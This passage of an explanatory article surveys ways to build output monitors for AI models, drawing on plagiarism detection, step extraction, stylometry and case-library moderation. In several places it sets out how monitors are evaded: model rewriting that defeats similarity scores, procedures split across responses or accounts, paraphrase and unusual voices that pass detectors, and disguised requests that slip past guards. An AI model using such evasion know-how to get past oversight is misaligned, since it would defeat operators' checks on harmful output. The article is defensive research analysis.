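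Maisch and colleagues dealt with restructuring by extending the first defence. Their software, Nocte, turns each program into a graph of its grammar, its order of execution and the flow of data through it. It then replaces equivalent constructions with a single standard form, for example by turning every "for" loop into a "while" loop. After restructuring, the median similarity of copies was 76 to 92 percentage points above that of unrelated programs, compared with 8 to 19 for plain JPlag in Sağlam and Schmid's test. But the test used only changes that Nocte can undo. Nocte made almost no difference against rewriting by GPT-4, presumably because a language model isn't limited to a list of known changes.

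Newer AI agents can rewrite whole projects. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, released an AI agent's rewrite of it under a more permissive licence. The original author objected, and the maintainer replied that JPlag had found a similarity of at most 1.29%.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low similarity score shows that code was written independently. They gave three agents the source code of six projects and asked for a version of each with a new architecture, 54 times in all. Of the rewrites, 46 passed a fixed set of tests of the program's behaviour, and 42 scored below 25% on JPlag. Twenty-two scored no higher than 10.5%, a level that rewrites of two different projects could reach by chance. Scores also varied widely between identical runs.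 One agent's three rewrites of the same project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%.

Fedorov and Monden (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, had more success with Java opcodes, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. They compared runs of one to six opcodes and found them still effective on code that language models had paraphrased. They used single files, which leave less room for redesign than whole projects, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

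### What the task imposes

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for traces that might survive a redesign, such as the outside libraries a program uses, its distinctive constants, and its call structure (which functions call which). The rewrites kept 54% of the original's outside libraries, while unrelated projects contained 10% of them. One of the researchers then wrote a new program for each task from a description, without copying from the original. These independent programs also contained 54% of the libraries, and they matched the call structure about as often as the rewrites did (36% and 34%). The shared libraries are therefore not good evidence of copying, since any program that swaps faces in a video, for example, needs much the same ones.

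The comparison uses one independent program per project, and the researcher extended these programs after seeing the first results. Even so, it shows why a plagiarism detector needs testing on independent work on the same task.

A policy that forbids a certain kind of program covers independently written versions as well as copies, so an output monitor needs to detect more than copying. The features that a task imposes are poor evidence of copying, but they could help a monitor recognise the task. Moumoula and colleagues did not test this. Unrelated projects are easy to tell apart, but it would be harder to distinguish forbidden programs from legitimate ones that do similar things. For example, backup software and ransomware both go through a user's folders and encrypt files.

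### Steps and quantities in a response

For ordinary prose, the closest equivalent to a token stream is a list of steps, with the things and quantities each one involves and the earlier steps it depends on. These two invented recipes differ in wording and order:

- "Whisk 200 g of flour with two eggs and 300 ml of milk, and rest the batter for 30 minutes. Melt 20 g of butter in a pan, then fry the batter a ladleful at a time."
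- "Have a hot pan ready, with 20 g of butter in it. The mixture, 0.3 litres of milk beaten with a pair of eggs and 200 g of flour, must stand for half an hour before you fry any of it."

Software that converts the units and recognises the synonyms could extract the same table from both:

| Step | Action | Items and quantities | Must come after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix | Flour 200 g, eggs 2, milk 300 ml | – |
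| 2 | Rest | 30 minutes | Step 1 |
| 3 | Heat fat in a pan | Butter 20 g | – |
| 4 | Fry | – | Steps 2 and 3 |

Comparing the steps in the order they appear would make the recipes look different, because the second mentions the pan first. The last column solves this. The butter can go into the pan at any time before the frying, so three of the 24 possible orders work, and all three have the same dependencies. If none of the steps depended on each other, all 24 orders would work, and the order would not help us tell whether two texts matched.

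Innocent texts can also share a structure. Recipes for Yorkshire pudding and pancakes both mix flour, eggs and milk, rest the batter, heat some fat and then cook, so their dependencies are identical. Only the quantities, the fat and the final step in the oven differ. A monitor that just counted matching features would confuse the two dishes, and it might confuse a forbidden procedure with a routine one from the same field in the same way. It would have to give more weight to the few details that distinguish them.

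### Systems that already extract steps

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAV, a tool researchers use to grade attacks on AI models after the fact. A language model copies out the steps in a response, then works out which steps depend on others, using a shuffled list so that the original order can't influence it. Of 807 responses from five public safety datasets, 39.9% contained an ordered procedure, with the share ranging from 24.5% to 65.8%. A second model judged 91% of the extracted lists equivalent to the original responses. Extraction therefore seems feasible, but most of the responses had no sequence of steps to compare.

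SEAV's later stages check whether the instructions would work. Wu and colleagues tested this on 137 harmless how-to guides, which they reordered in two ways, one that still worked and one that didn't. Of the guides it had initially judged successful, SEAV changed its verdict on 9.6% for the working order and 61.0% for the broken one. The corresponding figures for StrongREJECT, an existing grading method, were 0.0% and 1.5%. StrongREJECT's insensitivity to order would be an advantage in a monitor, since forbidden instructions break the policy even in the wrong order, though Wu and colleagues count it as a weakness. SEAV also searches the web to check each step, which would be too slow for most live services.

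Two other systems can check steps while a model is running. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that splits a model's reasoning at blank lines, judges each piece together with everything before it, and stops the model if it finds a problem. The monitor looks for errors in reasoning, not harmful procedures. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for AI agents that can judge an action before the agent carries it out, or review a finished task and identify the unsafe step. An agent's actions are already a list, so the guard doesn't have to extract them from prose. *How2Everything* (2026) describes software that collects step-by-step procedures from web pages on a large scale to test and improve how well models write them.

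None of these systems compares the steps of a live response with those of a forbidden procedure. The idea that such a comparison would catch more disguised content is an inference from plagiarism detection. A cautious first test would give an existing guard model the extracted table alongside the response, then measure whether the model misses fewer reworded procedures and whether it flags more harmless ones from the same field.

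Even if that worked, it would help only with responses long enough to have a structure. A harmful answer may be a single name or number, or a user may spread a procedure over several responses so that each contains only one step and has no order to compare. So an operator would still need an ordinary monitor on all traffic, and could reserve structural comparison for long procedures and code.

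## What does authorship attribution add?

Two cooks who write down the same recipe will list the same steps, but one may start every sentence with a verb while the other keeps writing "then" and "just". Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures these habits, which structural comparison ignores. Researchers use it for attribution and verification. Attribution software compares a text of unknown authorship with the writing of several candidates and picks the most similar one. It always picks someone, even if the true author isn't on the list. Verification software avoids that mistake by deciding whether one person wrote two texts, but it needs a threshold for how similar they must be.

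The best features are habits that writers repeat without much thought, whatever their subject. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" qualify because writers need them in every text and they carry little content. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to attribute disputed essays in the *Federalist Papers* to James Madison. Character n-grams capture word endings, spellings and contractions, but also the topic, since a text about bridges will repeat "brid". Other common features are punctuation and syntax, such as the tenses and types of subordinate clause a writer uses. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) point out in *STEB* that researchers have never agreed on a best set of features.

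### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows, an Australian literary scholar, published a simple measure of the difference between two styles. The software takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts, nearly all of them function words, and calculates how often each occurs per 1,000 words. It then standardises each frequency using the word's average and standard deviation (its typical spread around the average) across the collection:

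z = (frequency in this text − average frequency) / standard deviation

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

Delta = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

Here z₁ to zₙ are the z-scores of the n words in the disputed text, and z₁′ to zₙ′ are their z-scores in the candidate's writing. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

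| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (1.0) | 64 (0.5) | 52 (−1.0) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 30 (0.0) | 25 (−1.0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6 (1.0) | 6.5 (1.5) | 4 (−1.0) |

For author A, Delta is (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. For author B, it is (2.0 + 0.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.33. The disputed text is closer to A, although its rate of "and" matches B's. Standardising stops the most common words from dominating the result. B and the disputed text differ by 16 uses of "the" per 1,000 words and by only two uses of "but", yet both differences count equally because the rate of "but" normally varies much less.

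Real analyses compare the frequencies of a hundred or more words, and they need long texts. In a 200-word answer, a writer with average habits uses "but" once. A second "but" raises the frequency from 5 to 10 per 1,000 words, which is five standard deviations in the table. Chance therefore affects word frequencies much more than habit does in short texts, and many chatbot answers are only a few hundred words long.

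### Style embeddings

A style embedding places texts by the same author close together, while a semantic embedding does this for texts with similar meanings. Developers usually train a style embedding model on pairs of texts, moving the two embeddings closer together if the texts share an author and further apart if they don't. LUAR, one of the best-known models, was trained this way on Reddit posts.

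Because people keep returning to the same subjects, a model can match their posts by topic and learn nothing about style. If one Reddit user always writes about beekeeping, for example, the model can match the posts by looking for bees. Developers have tried several remedies. The model CISR trained on same-author pairs that dealt with different topics, MSR hid some of the content words, and StyleDistance used synthetic examples designed to separate style from topic.

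Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models and simpler methods on 96 datasets. The table shows two of their tests, scored out of 100. In the first, the software searches a large pool for other texts by the same author. It gets full marks for ranking a correct text first, half for ranking it second and a third for ranking it third. In the second, the software matches texts by a feature of style such as formality, sometimes with a decoy that shares the topic but not the style.

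| Method | Finding the same author | Matching by style |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| STAR, trained on social media | 67.0 | 23.9 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.0 |
| Weighted n-grams | 51.0 | 13.7 |
| Function words | 43.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a semantic model | 35.2 | 23.1 |

No model was best at both finding authors and matching texts by style. LUAR was best at finding authors but did badly at matching by style, and Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that models like it may benefit from clues mixed up with content. StyleDistance was much better at separating style from content, but it found fewer authors. Embeddings that place paraphrases close together are a poor guide to who wrote them. The semantic model ranks among the top five on a standard test of general-purpose embeddings, yet counting function words worked better for finding authors.

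### Changes of style within a document

Intrinsic detection applies verification inside a single document. The software divides the text into sentences or paragraphs, computes features or an embedding for each, and decides at every boundary whether the author has changed. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) points out that this can help expose both plagiarism and gift authorship, in which a paper lists someone who didn't write it.

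*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) reports on twelve entries. The organisers built 18,000 documents from Reddit comments and divided them equally into three difficulty levels. In the easy documents the topic varies, which helps reveal a change of author. In the hard ones all sentences share a topic and have similar styles. For 2026 the organisers switched to fan fiction (stories by fans that reuse existing characters). In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own system and earlier ones on both years' data.

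The scores below average the F1 for boundaries with a change and the F1 for boundaries without one.

| System and data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entries of 2024, between paragraphs | 0.991 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| Best entries of 2025, between sentences | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Always answering "no change", 2025 | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
| DeBERTa classifier, 2026 validation data | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
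| DeBERTa plus style embeddings, 2026 validation data | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

The two leading teams of 2025 both used DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. DeBERTa's medium score fell from 0.82 to 0.63 on the fan fiction, even though the new training set has ten times as many sentences. The 2026 figures may also be too high, because Sung and colleagues chose their settings on the same data. They suspect that systems did well on the Reddit documents partly by spotting transition words rather than changes of style. Stitched-together comments also lack the smooth joins that co-authors, or a careful plagiarist, would write.

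Sung and colleagues built their own system by retraining Linq to recognise authors. Linq is the embedding model that PAN's organisers had used as a plagiarism baseline. Retraining raised its score on the medium fan fiction from 0.61 to 0.68. Giving it several sentences on each side of a boundary raised the score to 0.71, since a longer passage shows more of a writer's habits.

Genre had a larger effect. On documents that Sung and colleagues assembled from five genres, the DeBERTa classifier scored 0.91 on science and technology forums but only 0.61 on instructions. Their retrained model scored 0.74 on the forums and 0.69 on instructions. Instructions follow a standard format with fixed technical terms, so they leave little room for personal style. Step-by-step instructions are also among the outputs that monitors most need to catch.

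### Detecting machine-written text

Language models have recognisable styles too, and PAN runs a separate competition for detectors that distinguish their writing from people's. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which drew 24 detectors. The organisers collected essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction, then had 14 models write texts from summaries of the originals.

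| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, a retrained Qwen3 model | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The winner was far ahead of the rest. Only eight teams beat the word-frequency baseline, and one entry flagged every human text. On a small set of texts unlike the training data, the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the human writing on average. An excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty was among the hardest texts to classify, perhaps because legal prose is as regular as a model's.

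The test also included deliberately disguised texts. Some were essays by volunteers whom earlier researchers had asked to hide their personal style. The detectors still mostly recognised these as human, though the volunteers had been trying to avoid sounding like themselves, not to sound like a machine. Disguise worked better for models, and telling one to adopt an unusual voice was enough to get many of its texts past most detectors. Only one disguise affected the winning detector, which missed 42% of the texts reworded by a paraphrasing program, although the program often damaged the text badly.

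Texts of mixed authorship are even harder to classify. In a second task, entrants sorted texts into six categories, including human writing polished by a model and machine writing edited by a person. The best of 21 entries reached an F1 score of 0.65.

The organisers also used imitation in both years. For the 2025 essays and fiction, they generally told the models to follow the original author's style, and PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) says that the 2026 models had instructions to mimic a specific human author. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that one company's detector scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts and 0.891 on the 2026 test texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cause of the drop is unclear because PAN had announced that the 2026 test would contain surprises, such as new models or unknown disguises.

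A detector can also learn to rely on habits that disappear when the subject changes. In another 2026 task, entrants had to say whether a person or a model had written the reasoning behind an answer. All the training examples were mathematical, but 84% of the test came from other fields, mainly business and finance. Condrey found that a "Final Answer" label, which one model often added, appeared in 94% of the training examples and none of the test examples. His first classifier scored 0.97 on held-out training data and 0.69 on the test.

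Condrey then removed five such features and added measures of vocabulary that can be calculated for any text, such as the share of words that occur only once. These measures raised the score by 0.172 on held-out training data but by only 0.009 on the test. A feature that exists in every genre may still distinguish human from machine writing in only some of them. Condrey's final system used the verdict of two Claude models when they agreed and the classifier when they disagreed. It scored 0.85 and won the task.

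### What a monitor can use

Classifying an AI model's response as machine-written adds no information, but a break in style within the response may mark a passage that the model memorised from its training data or copied from a document the user supplied. The operator could then run an external detector on that passage alone. But quotations, tables and code also break the style of an ordinary answer, so a break is only a reason to look more closely.

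Style may also suggest that a passage came from a different model. This could matter when an AI agent passes on text from other agents, because a monitor tuned to one model's writing may do worse on another's. A match with a stored output from the other model would be much better evidence of the source than style.

Style can't show whether a response is harmful. Instructions for making a poison and a leaflet on treating its victims can use the same short imperative sentences, and the instructions are just as dangerous when rewritten as a friendly letter. PAN's 2026 competition reflects this, since Bevendorff and colleagues made identifying who wrote a piece of reasoning and judging whether it is safe separate tasks. Condrey came first of nine teams on authorship and third of seven on safety, with a score of 0.66. The safety entry used language models' judgements of the request and the reasoning,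 along with a search for phrases of refusal, but no analysis of style.

### How style misled a benchmark

A guard model may respond to style even when nobody wants it to. Waibl and colleagues found a possible case while building BELLS-O, their comparison of 33 monitoring systems. They had used a Mistral model without safety restrictions to write 380 of the harmful requests. In the first run, one of the systems was Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model also made by Mistral, which they had prompted to act as a judge. It detected about 97% of the harmful requests and ranked first by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was recognising the writing style of a related model.

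To test this, they trained another model to turn Mistral's paraphrases of human texts back into the originals. They used it to reword the 380 requests and changed nothing else. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. If the rewording had simply made the requests look less harmful, the other systems should have missed more of them too.

The entire three-point drop had to come from the reworded requests. If the early run used the same 1,100 harmful requests as the final benchmark, Ministral missed about 33 more of them, or nearly 9% of those reworded. The Mistral generator had written only harmful requests, so any tendency to flag its style could only have raised the score.

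The evidence is still thin because it comes from one judge in one early run and concerns requests rather than responses. Waibl and colleagues also did not check independently whether the rewording had removed the generator's style. In the final benchmark, they found the synthetic requests slightly easier than the others for 20 of 24 systems, but the difference was no larger for Mistral's models than for the rest.

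Even so, developers can take simple precautions against the problem. If one model writes all the harmful examples in a training set, a guard can learn that model's style instead of the policy, then fail when another model produces the same content. If the same models write both the harmful and the harmless examples, their style no longer indicates which examples are harmful. Testing the guard on text from a model that contributed nothing to the training set would show whether it still depends on style.

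### Linking accounts and the cost to privacy

An operator might also use writing style to link accounts that belong to the same person. If a user splits a forbidden procedure across several accounts, one step in each, no single conversation looks dangerous. The operator would have to compare the style of the requests, because the responses are all in the model's style.

In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, LUAR ranked the right author first in 83% of searches, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. A popular service has far more accounts to search than this test did. If an operator compared one banned user with 100,000 other accounts and the detector wrongly matched only 1% of them, 1,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. Many of them could share the banned user's profession or interests, since the models that find authors best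 seem to rely partly on content. Requests are also often very short, and a user can have a model rewrite them in someone else's voice, which could hide the real author or cast suspicion on another person.

Such errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because a style match, unlike a plagiarism report, may provide only a similarity score to check. An accused user would also find the match hard to rebut.

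Authorship attribution raises privacy problems even when its matches are correct. To link accounts, the operator has to profile the writing of users who have done nothing wrong, including people who use a second account to ask about an illness or a problem at work. Users can change a username far more easily than their writing habits. A profile may also reveal demographic traits, which are the subject of nine datasets in *STEB*. Governments are interested in the same methods. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, partly funded the work of Sung and colleagues, who mention detecting account hijacking as one use for it.

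An operator could limit the harm by profiling only accounts that the ordinary monitor has already flagged for serious violations and deleting the profiles after a fixed period. It could also use matches only to choose accounts for a person to review, and never ban an account because of a match alone.

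## Can a monitor match outputs against a library of known cases?

An external plagiarism detector compares an essay with existing texts. An output monitor can work similarly if its operator keeps a library of past cases, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The monitor computes an embedding of each new response, fetches the stored cases with the closest embeddings (its nearest neighbours) and uses them to classify the response.

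Finding similar cases in the library is much like source retrieval in plagiarism detection. Judging the new text is harder than text alignment, because the monitor has to decide whether it breaks the same rule as the known case. Shared wording is an unreliable guide to this, since two fraudulent emails may not have a sentence in common, and a warning that quotes a fraudulent email may repeat nearly all of it.

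### Searching a provider's own outputs

An early version of the idea used no labels. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) wanted to recognise machine-written text after someone had reworded it. They trained DIPPER, a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and can reorder their content. Paraphrasing with DIPPER cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

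One proposed defence is for the company that runs a model to store everything the model writes and let people check a text against the archive. Rewording disturbs the statistical traces of machine writing but keeps most of the content, so a search can still find the original. Researchers tested this on two archives of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of old books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. With the threshold set so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, it recognised 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the reworded Wikipedia passages.

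With only a million outputs in each archive, the figures were 98.3% and 90.0%. A bigger archive is more likely to contain something that resembles an innocent text, so the threshold has to rise. Short texts were also hard to match: the search found fewer than a quarter of the reworded passages from only 20 tokens, and its performance began to level off at about 50. BM25, which counts shared words, did better than embeddings, as it did in one of the PAN 2026 comparisons.

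Krishna and colleagues reworded each text only once and expected further rounds to distort its meaning too much. Later researchers found that repeated rewording gets many texts past this kind of search.

A match with the archive shows that the company's model wrote a text, but not that the text is harmful. A monitor could instead search only the outputs that reviewers have already judged harmful. It would catch a paraphrase of one of these outputs, but similarity alone would not be enough to judge a response that only resembles one.

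### Showing a classifier similar cases

Meta's Class-RAG leaves that judgement to a language model. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, giving a model relevant documents along with its task.) It checks users' requests, mainly the kind sent to image generators, not responses. Its original library, described in *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024), has 7,050 requests, about half of them safe. Each comes with a label and a short explanation written by a larger model. For every new request, the software fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for this task then reads the request and the four examples and estimates the probability that the request is unsafe.

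Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1. On I2P++, a set of requests from outside the training data, Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library. After the researchers added 1,691 examples from two outside datasets, it scored 0.791 without retraining. On the other outside dataset, the score rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

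The improvement on I2P++ is impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The new examples came from the same two datasets as the test requests, so the library contained examples similar to those requests. In addition, all the safe requests were captions from a collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones came from a different source. The new examples may therefore have helped the classifier recognise captions as well as harm.

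Adding 212 examples to the library more than doubled the score on I2P++, from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. These scores are averages over the original requests and eight versions disguised by changes to characters, such as typing errors, extra spaces and lookalike letters. On Class-RAG's own dataset, the same average was 0.938, against 0.908 for a Llama 3 classifier without a library. The researchers didn't test paraphrase, so the results don't show whether the nearest examples would still be the right ones after a thorough rewording.

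### Letting the cases decide

A monitor can also decide directly from the search results, without a classifier. *RAR* (retrieval augmented rejection; Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) does this for chatbots that already search a document collection before they answer. It adds decoy documents describing malicious intentions to the collection. If a search on the user's question returns too many decoys, or ranks one too highly, the system refuses to answer.

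| System | Unsafe questions blocked | Safe questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | 88.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals | 69.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 2.2% |

RAR blocked the most unsafe questions, but it also blocked more than a quarter of the safe ones. A different threshold would change that balance. The decoys also covered the same 98 subtopics as the test questions, but a real user may ask about something the library doesn't cover.

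*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method for posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A language model first turns each post into a structured record containing six to eight suspicious fragments of the original wording, a summary of the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. The software embeds the record and fetches the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, and average similarity breaks ties. If the post meets none of the thresholds, it goes to a human reviewer.

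In the invented example below, a monitor uses this rule with five neighbours to check a leaflet that teaches bank customers to spot fake emails.

| Stored case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank email | Unsafe | 0.86 | 0.80 | Unsafe |
| Advice on recognising fake emails | Safe | 0.84 | 0.78 | Safe |
| Script for a fraudulent phone call | Unsafe | 0.81 | 0.88 | None |
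| News report on bank fraud | Safe | 0.79 | 0.75 | Safe |
| Message asking staff for passwords | Unsafe | 0.76 | 0.82 | None |

The leaflet passes by two votes to one. It would fail by three to two if every neighbour voted, and it would also fail if the monitor copied the closest case's label. Lu and colleagues chose each threshold by trying different values on a separate set of labelled posts. Cases where the harm is only implied got higher thresholds because many innocent posts resemble them.

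They tested the system on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as one for factual statements about one person. This changed the labels of a fifth of the posts, though the text of the posts stayed the same. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
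|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw worked under the new policy without retraining, but only because its library was relabeled. If the library's labels changed at the same rate as those in the whole dataset, about 8,000 were corrected. A model retrained on the same corrections might also have recovered much of the performance it lost.

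Much of the system's accuracy comes from the structured record. When the system embedded the raw text of a balanced set of 2,000 posts, 66% of those it labeled safe were safe, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 73% with a plain summary and 86% with the full record. Embeddings of the raw posts seem to have captured too much that was irrelevant to the policy. But the researchers didn't test deliberate disguise, and a writer who avoids suspicious wording may give the extraction model little to extract.

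### Why safe cases matter

If a library contains only unsafe cases, a monitor can't use it to check whether a text is closer to a safe one. Suppose a first-aid leaflet on poisoning and a reworded set of poisoning instructions both score 0.85 against the original instructions in the library, so no threshold can separate them. If the library also contains another first-aid leaflet, the new leaflet might score 0.92 against it, and the reworded instructions only 0.80. The monitor can then clear the new leaflet and still flag the instructions. The most useful safe cases are therefore those that resemble violations, since unrelated text such as cake recipes wouldn't help clear the leaflet.

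Each entry in the library built in *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a description of when to block a certain kind of request with one of when to allow a harmless request that looks similar. The system searches for relevant entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and a guard model judges the request using the rest. On AgentHarm, a test of requests to AI agents, the system refused between 7% and 14% of harmless tasks, depending on the attack used to disguise the harmful ones. Two earlier systems that stored past cases or rules without such pairs refused 27–32% and 52–53%.

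Part of this difference comes from Membrane's greater leniency. It let through 53% of the harmful tasks disguised by one persuasion technique, while the stricter of the two older systems let through 36%. A better test of the pairs is to switch off the step that learns from them. When Choi and colleagues did this, refusals of harmless requests on HarmBench, a test of ordinary chatbot requests, rose from 3.5% to 15.3%, and the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 9.1% to 12.3%. A change of threshold alone wouldn't normally increase both kinds of error.

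A classifier may not follow the safe examples in its library. Chen and colleagues swapped all the labels in Class-RAG's library and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict on more than 99% of the requests it had correctly called safe, but on only 12% of those it had correctly called unsafe. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. Safe examples added to stop false alarms may therefore have less effect than unsafe ones. In CaseLaw, by contrast, a safe case that meets its threshold counts as much as an unsafe one.

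The source of the safe examples also matters. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models examples of past moderation decisions from the social network Bluesky. When the examples were the ten cases nearest to the post for each type of violation, the models flagged far too many posts. Ten typical cases of each type worked better. A likely reason for the excess flagging is that the safe examples all came from verified organisations, such as news outlets and government bodies, so an ordinary user's post may have looked much more like the nearest violations than the nearest safe examples.

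Some of the violations may also have been mislabeled. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated and judged 16% of them safe. Even with typical examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.60 with the written policy alone. Google's smaller Gemma 4 also did slightly worse with examples and took about 6.5 times as long, partly because many of the examples contained images.

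### Do libraries work for responses?

The systems described so far judge requests or social media posts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that also compares a model's responses with known harmful patterns, but such designs are still uncommon. The most useful evidence comes from *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of Class-RAG and RAR on five public sets of model responses. The table gives average F1 scores for recognising unsafe and safe responses.

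| System | Parameters | Unsafe responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, prompted, no library | 3 billion | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RAR | 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Class-RAG | 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PolicyMem | 3 billion | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The libraries helped mostly with safe responses, which the small Qwen model often misclassified on its own. But both library systems did worse than the trained guard models. GuardReasoner, one of those guards, is no larger, so size doesn't explain the gap. A version built for responses might do better, since RAR was designed for requests, the original Class-RAG used a larger model, and Bei and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system. Responses are also usually longer than requests, which makes a single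 embedding of the whole text less useful.

PolicyMem itself stores the policies instead of past cases. During training, it learns to represent each written policy as a small set of directions in the embedding space. It then measures how much of a response's vector lies along those directions:

score = |Uᵀz|²

Here z is the response's vector, scaled to length 1, and the columns of U are the policy's directions, which are at right angles to one another. For the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), a policy that covers only the first direction gives a score of 0.6² = 0.36. A policy that covers the first two gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the highest possible score. The language model that produced the vector then gives a verdict based only on a summary of the scores for all the policies.

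An operator can add a policy to PolicyMem by supplying its description. When Bei and colleagues added one dataset's policies without labelled examples from it, PolicyMem reached 92% of the detection score it had after full training on that dataset. It was much worse at identifying which policy a response had broken until it had about 50 examples of each policy. PolicyMem keeps some of a library's flexibility, but it needs a trained model to interpret what it stores.

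### Quick updates and visible reasons

Even if a library is less accurate than a trained guard model, an operator can correct it faster. Chen and colleagues say that an addition to Class-RAG's library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model usually takes days to weeks. An operator who finds a harmful response that the monitor missed can add it to the library the same day, along with a few safe lookalikes.

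A reviewer can also see the cases behind a flag, much as an examiner sees the matching passages in a plagiarism report. How fully those cases explain the flag depends on the design. In CaseLaw the votes are the decision, so the list of voting cases fully explains it. The training examples for Class-RAG include the cases that support each verdict, but in use the classifier produces only the verdict to save time, so a reviewer can see which four examples it received but not which of them affected the verdict. In either system, a moderator who disagrees with a stored label can correct it, which is far easier than finding the cause of an error inside a trained model.

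### Gaps in the library

A library helps only with harms that resemble something in it. *CARO* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises retrieval-based moderation for this reason, and Buonocore and Parimbelli call it RAR's main limitation. CaseLaw detects when it has no suitable precedent and passes the post to a person, but an output monitor can't keep a user waiting for a human reviewer. Its operator would have to let such responses through, block them, or pass them to an ordinary guard model. Using a guard model seems best, since unfamiliar responses will often be harmless.

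A library can cover more cases if its entries are more general. Membrane's entries, for example, describe the technique behind an attack rather than its subject. When Choi and colleagues built the library from one type of attack and tested it on others, it kept about 87% of its original F1 score. This is encouraging for detecting disguised content, because the attacks included persuasive rephrasing and nested instructions. But the attacks disguised the request, and a reworded response may not contain any recognisable technique.

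Extra cases help only if they add something new. With label proportions held constant, CaseLaw's average F1 rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000, but it fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library. Near-duplicates crowd out other neighbours, and if moderators made the same mistake on all of them, they all push the prediction towards that mistake. Average F1 fell about as far, to 69.3%, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and recall for the worst-detected label dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%. An operator therefore can't just store every flagged response, because a few common violations would soon fill the library.

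### What it costs to keep a library

Good labels take a lot of human work. Twenty senior moderators labelled CaseLaw's first cases in five rounds. In each round, other reviewers checked a random tenth of the labels, and the moderators had to redo the batch unless agreement exceeded 95%. Later cases come from the system's own logs and need a similar check. When a policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases by keyword and similarity, then revise them one by one.

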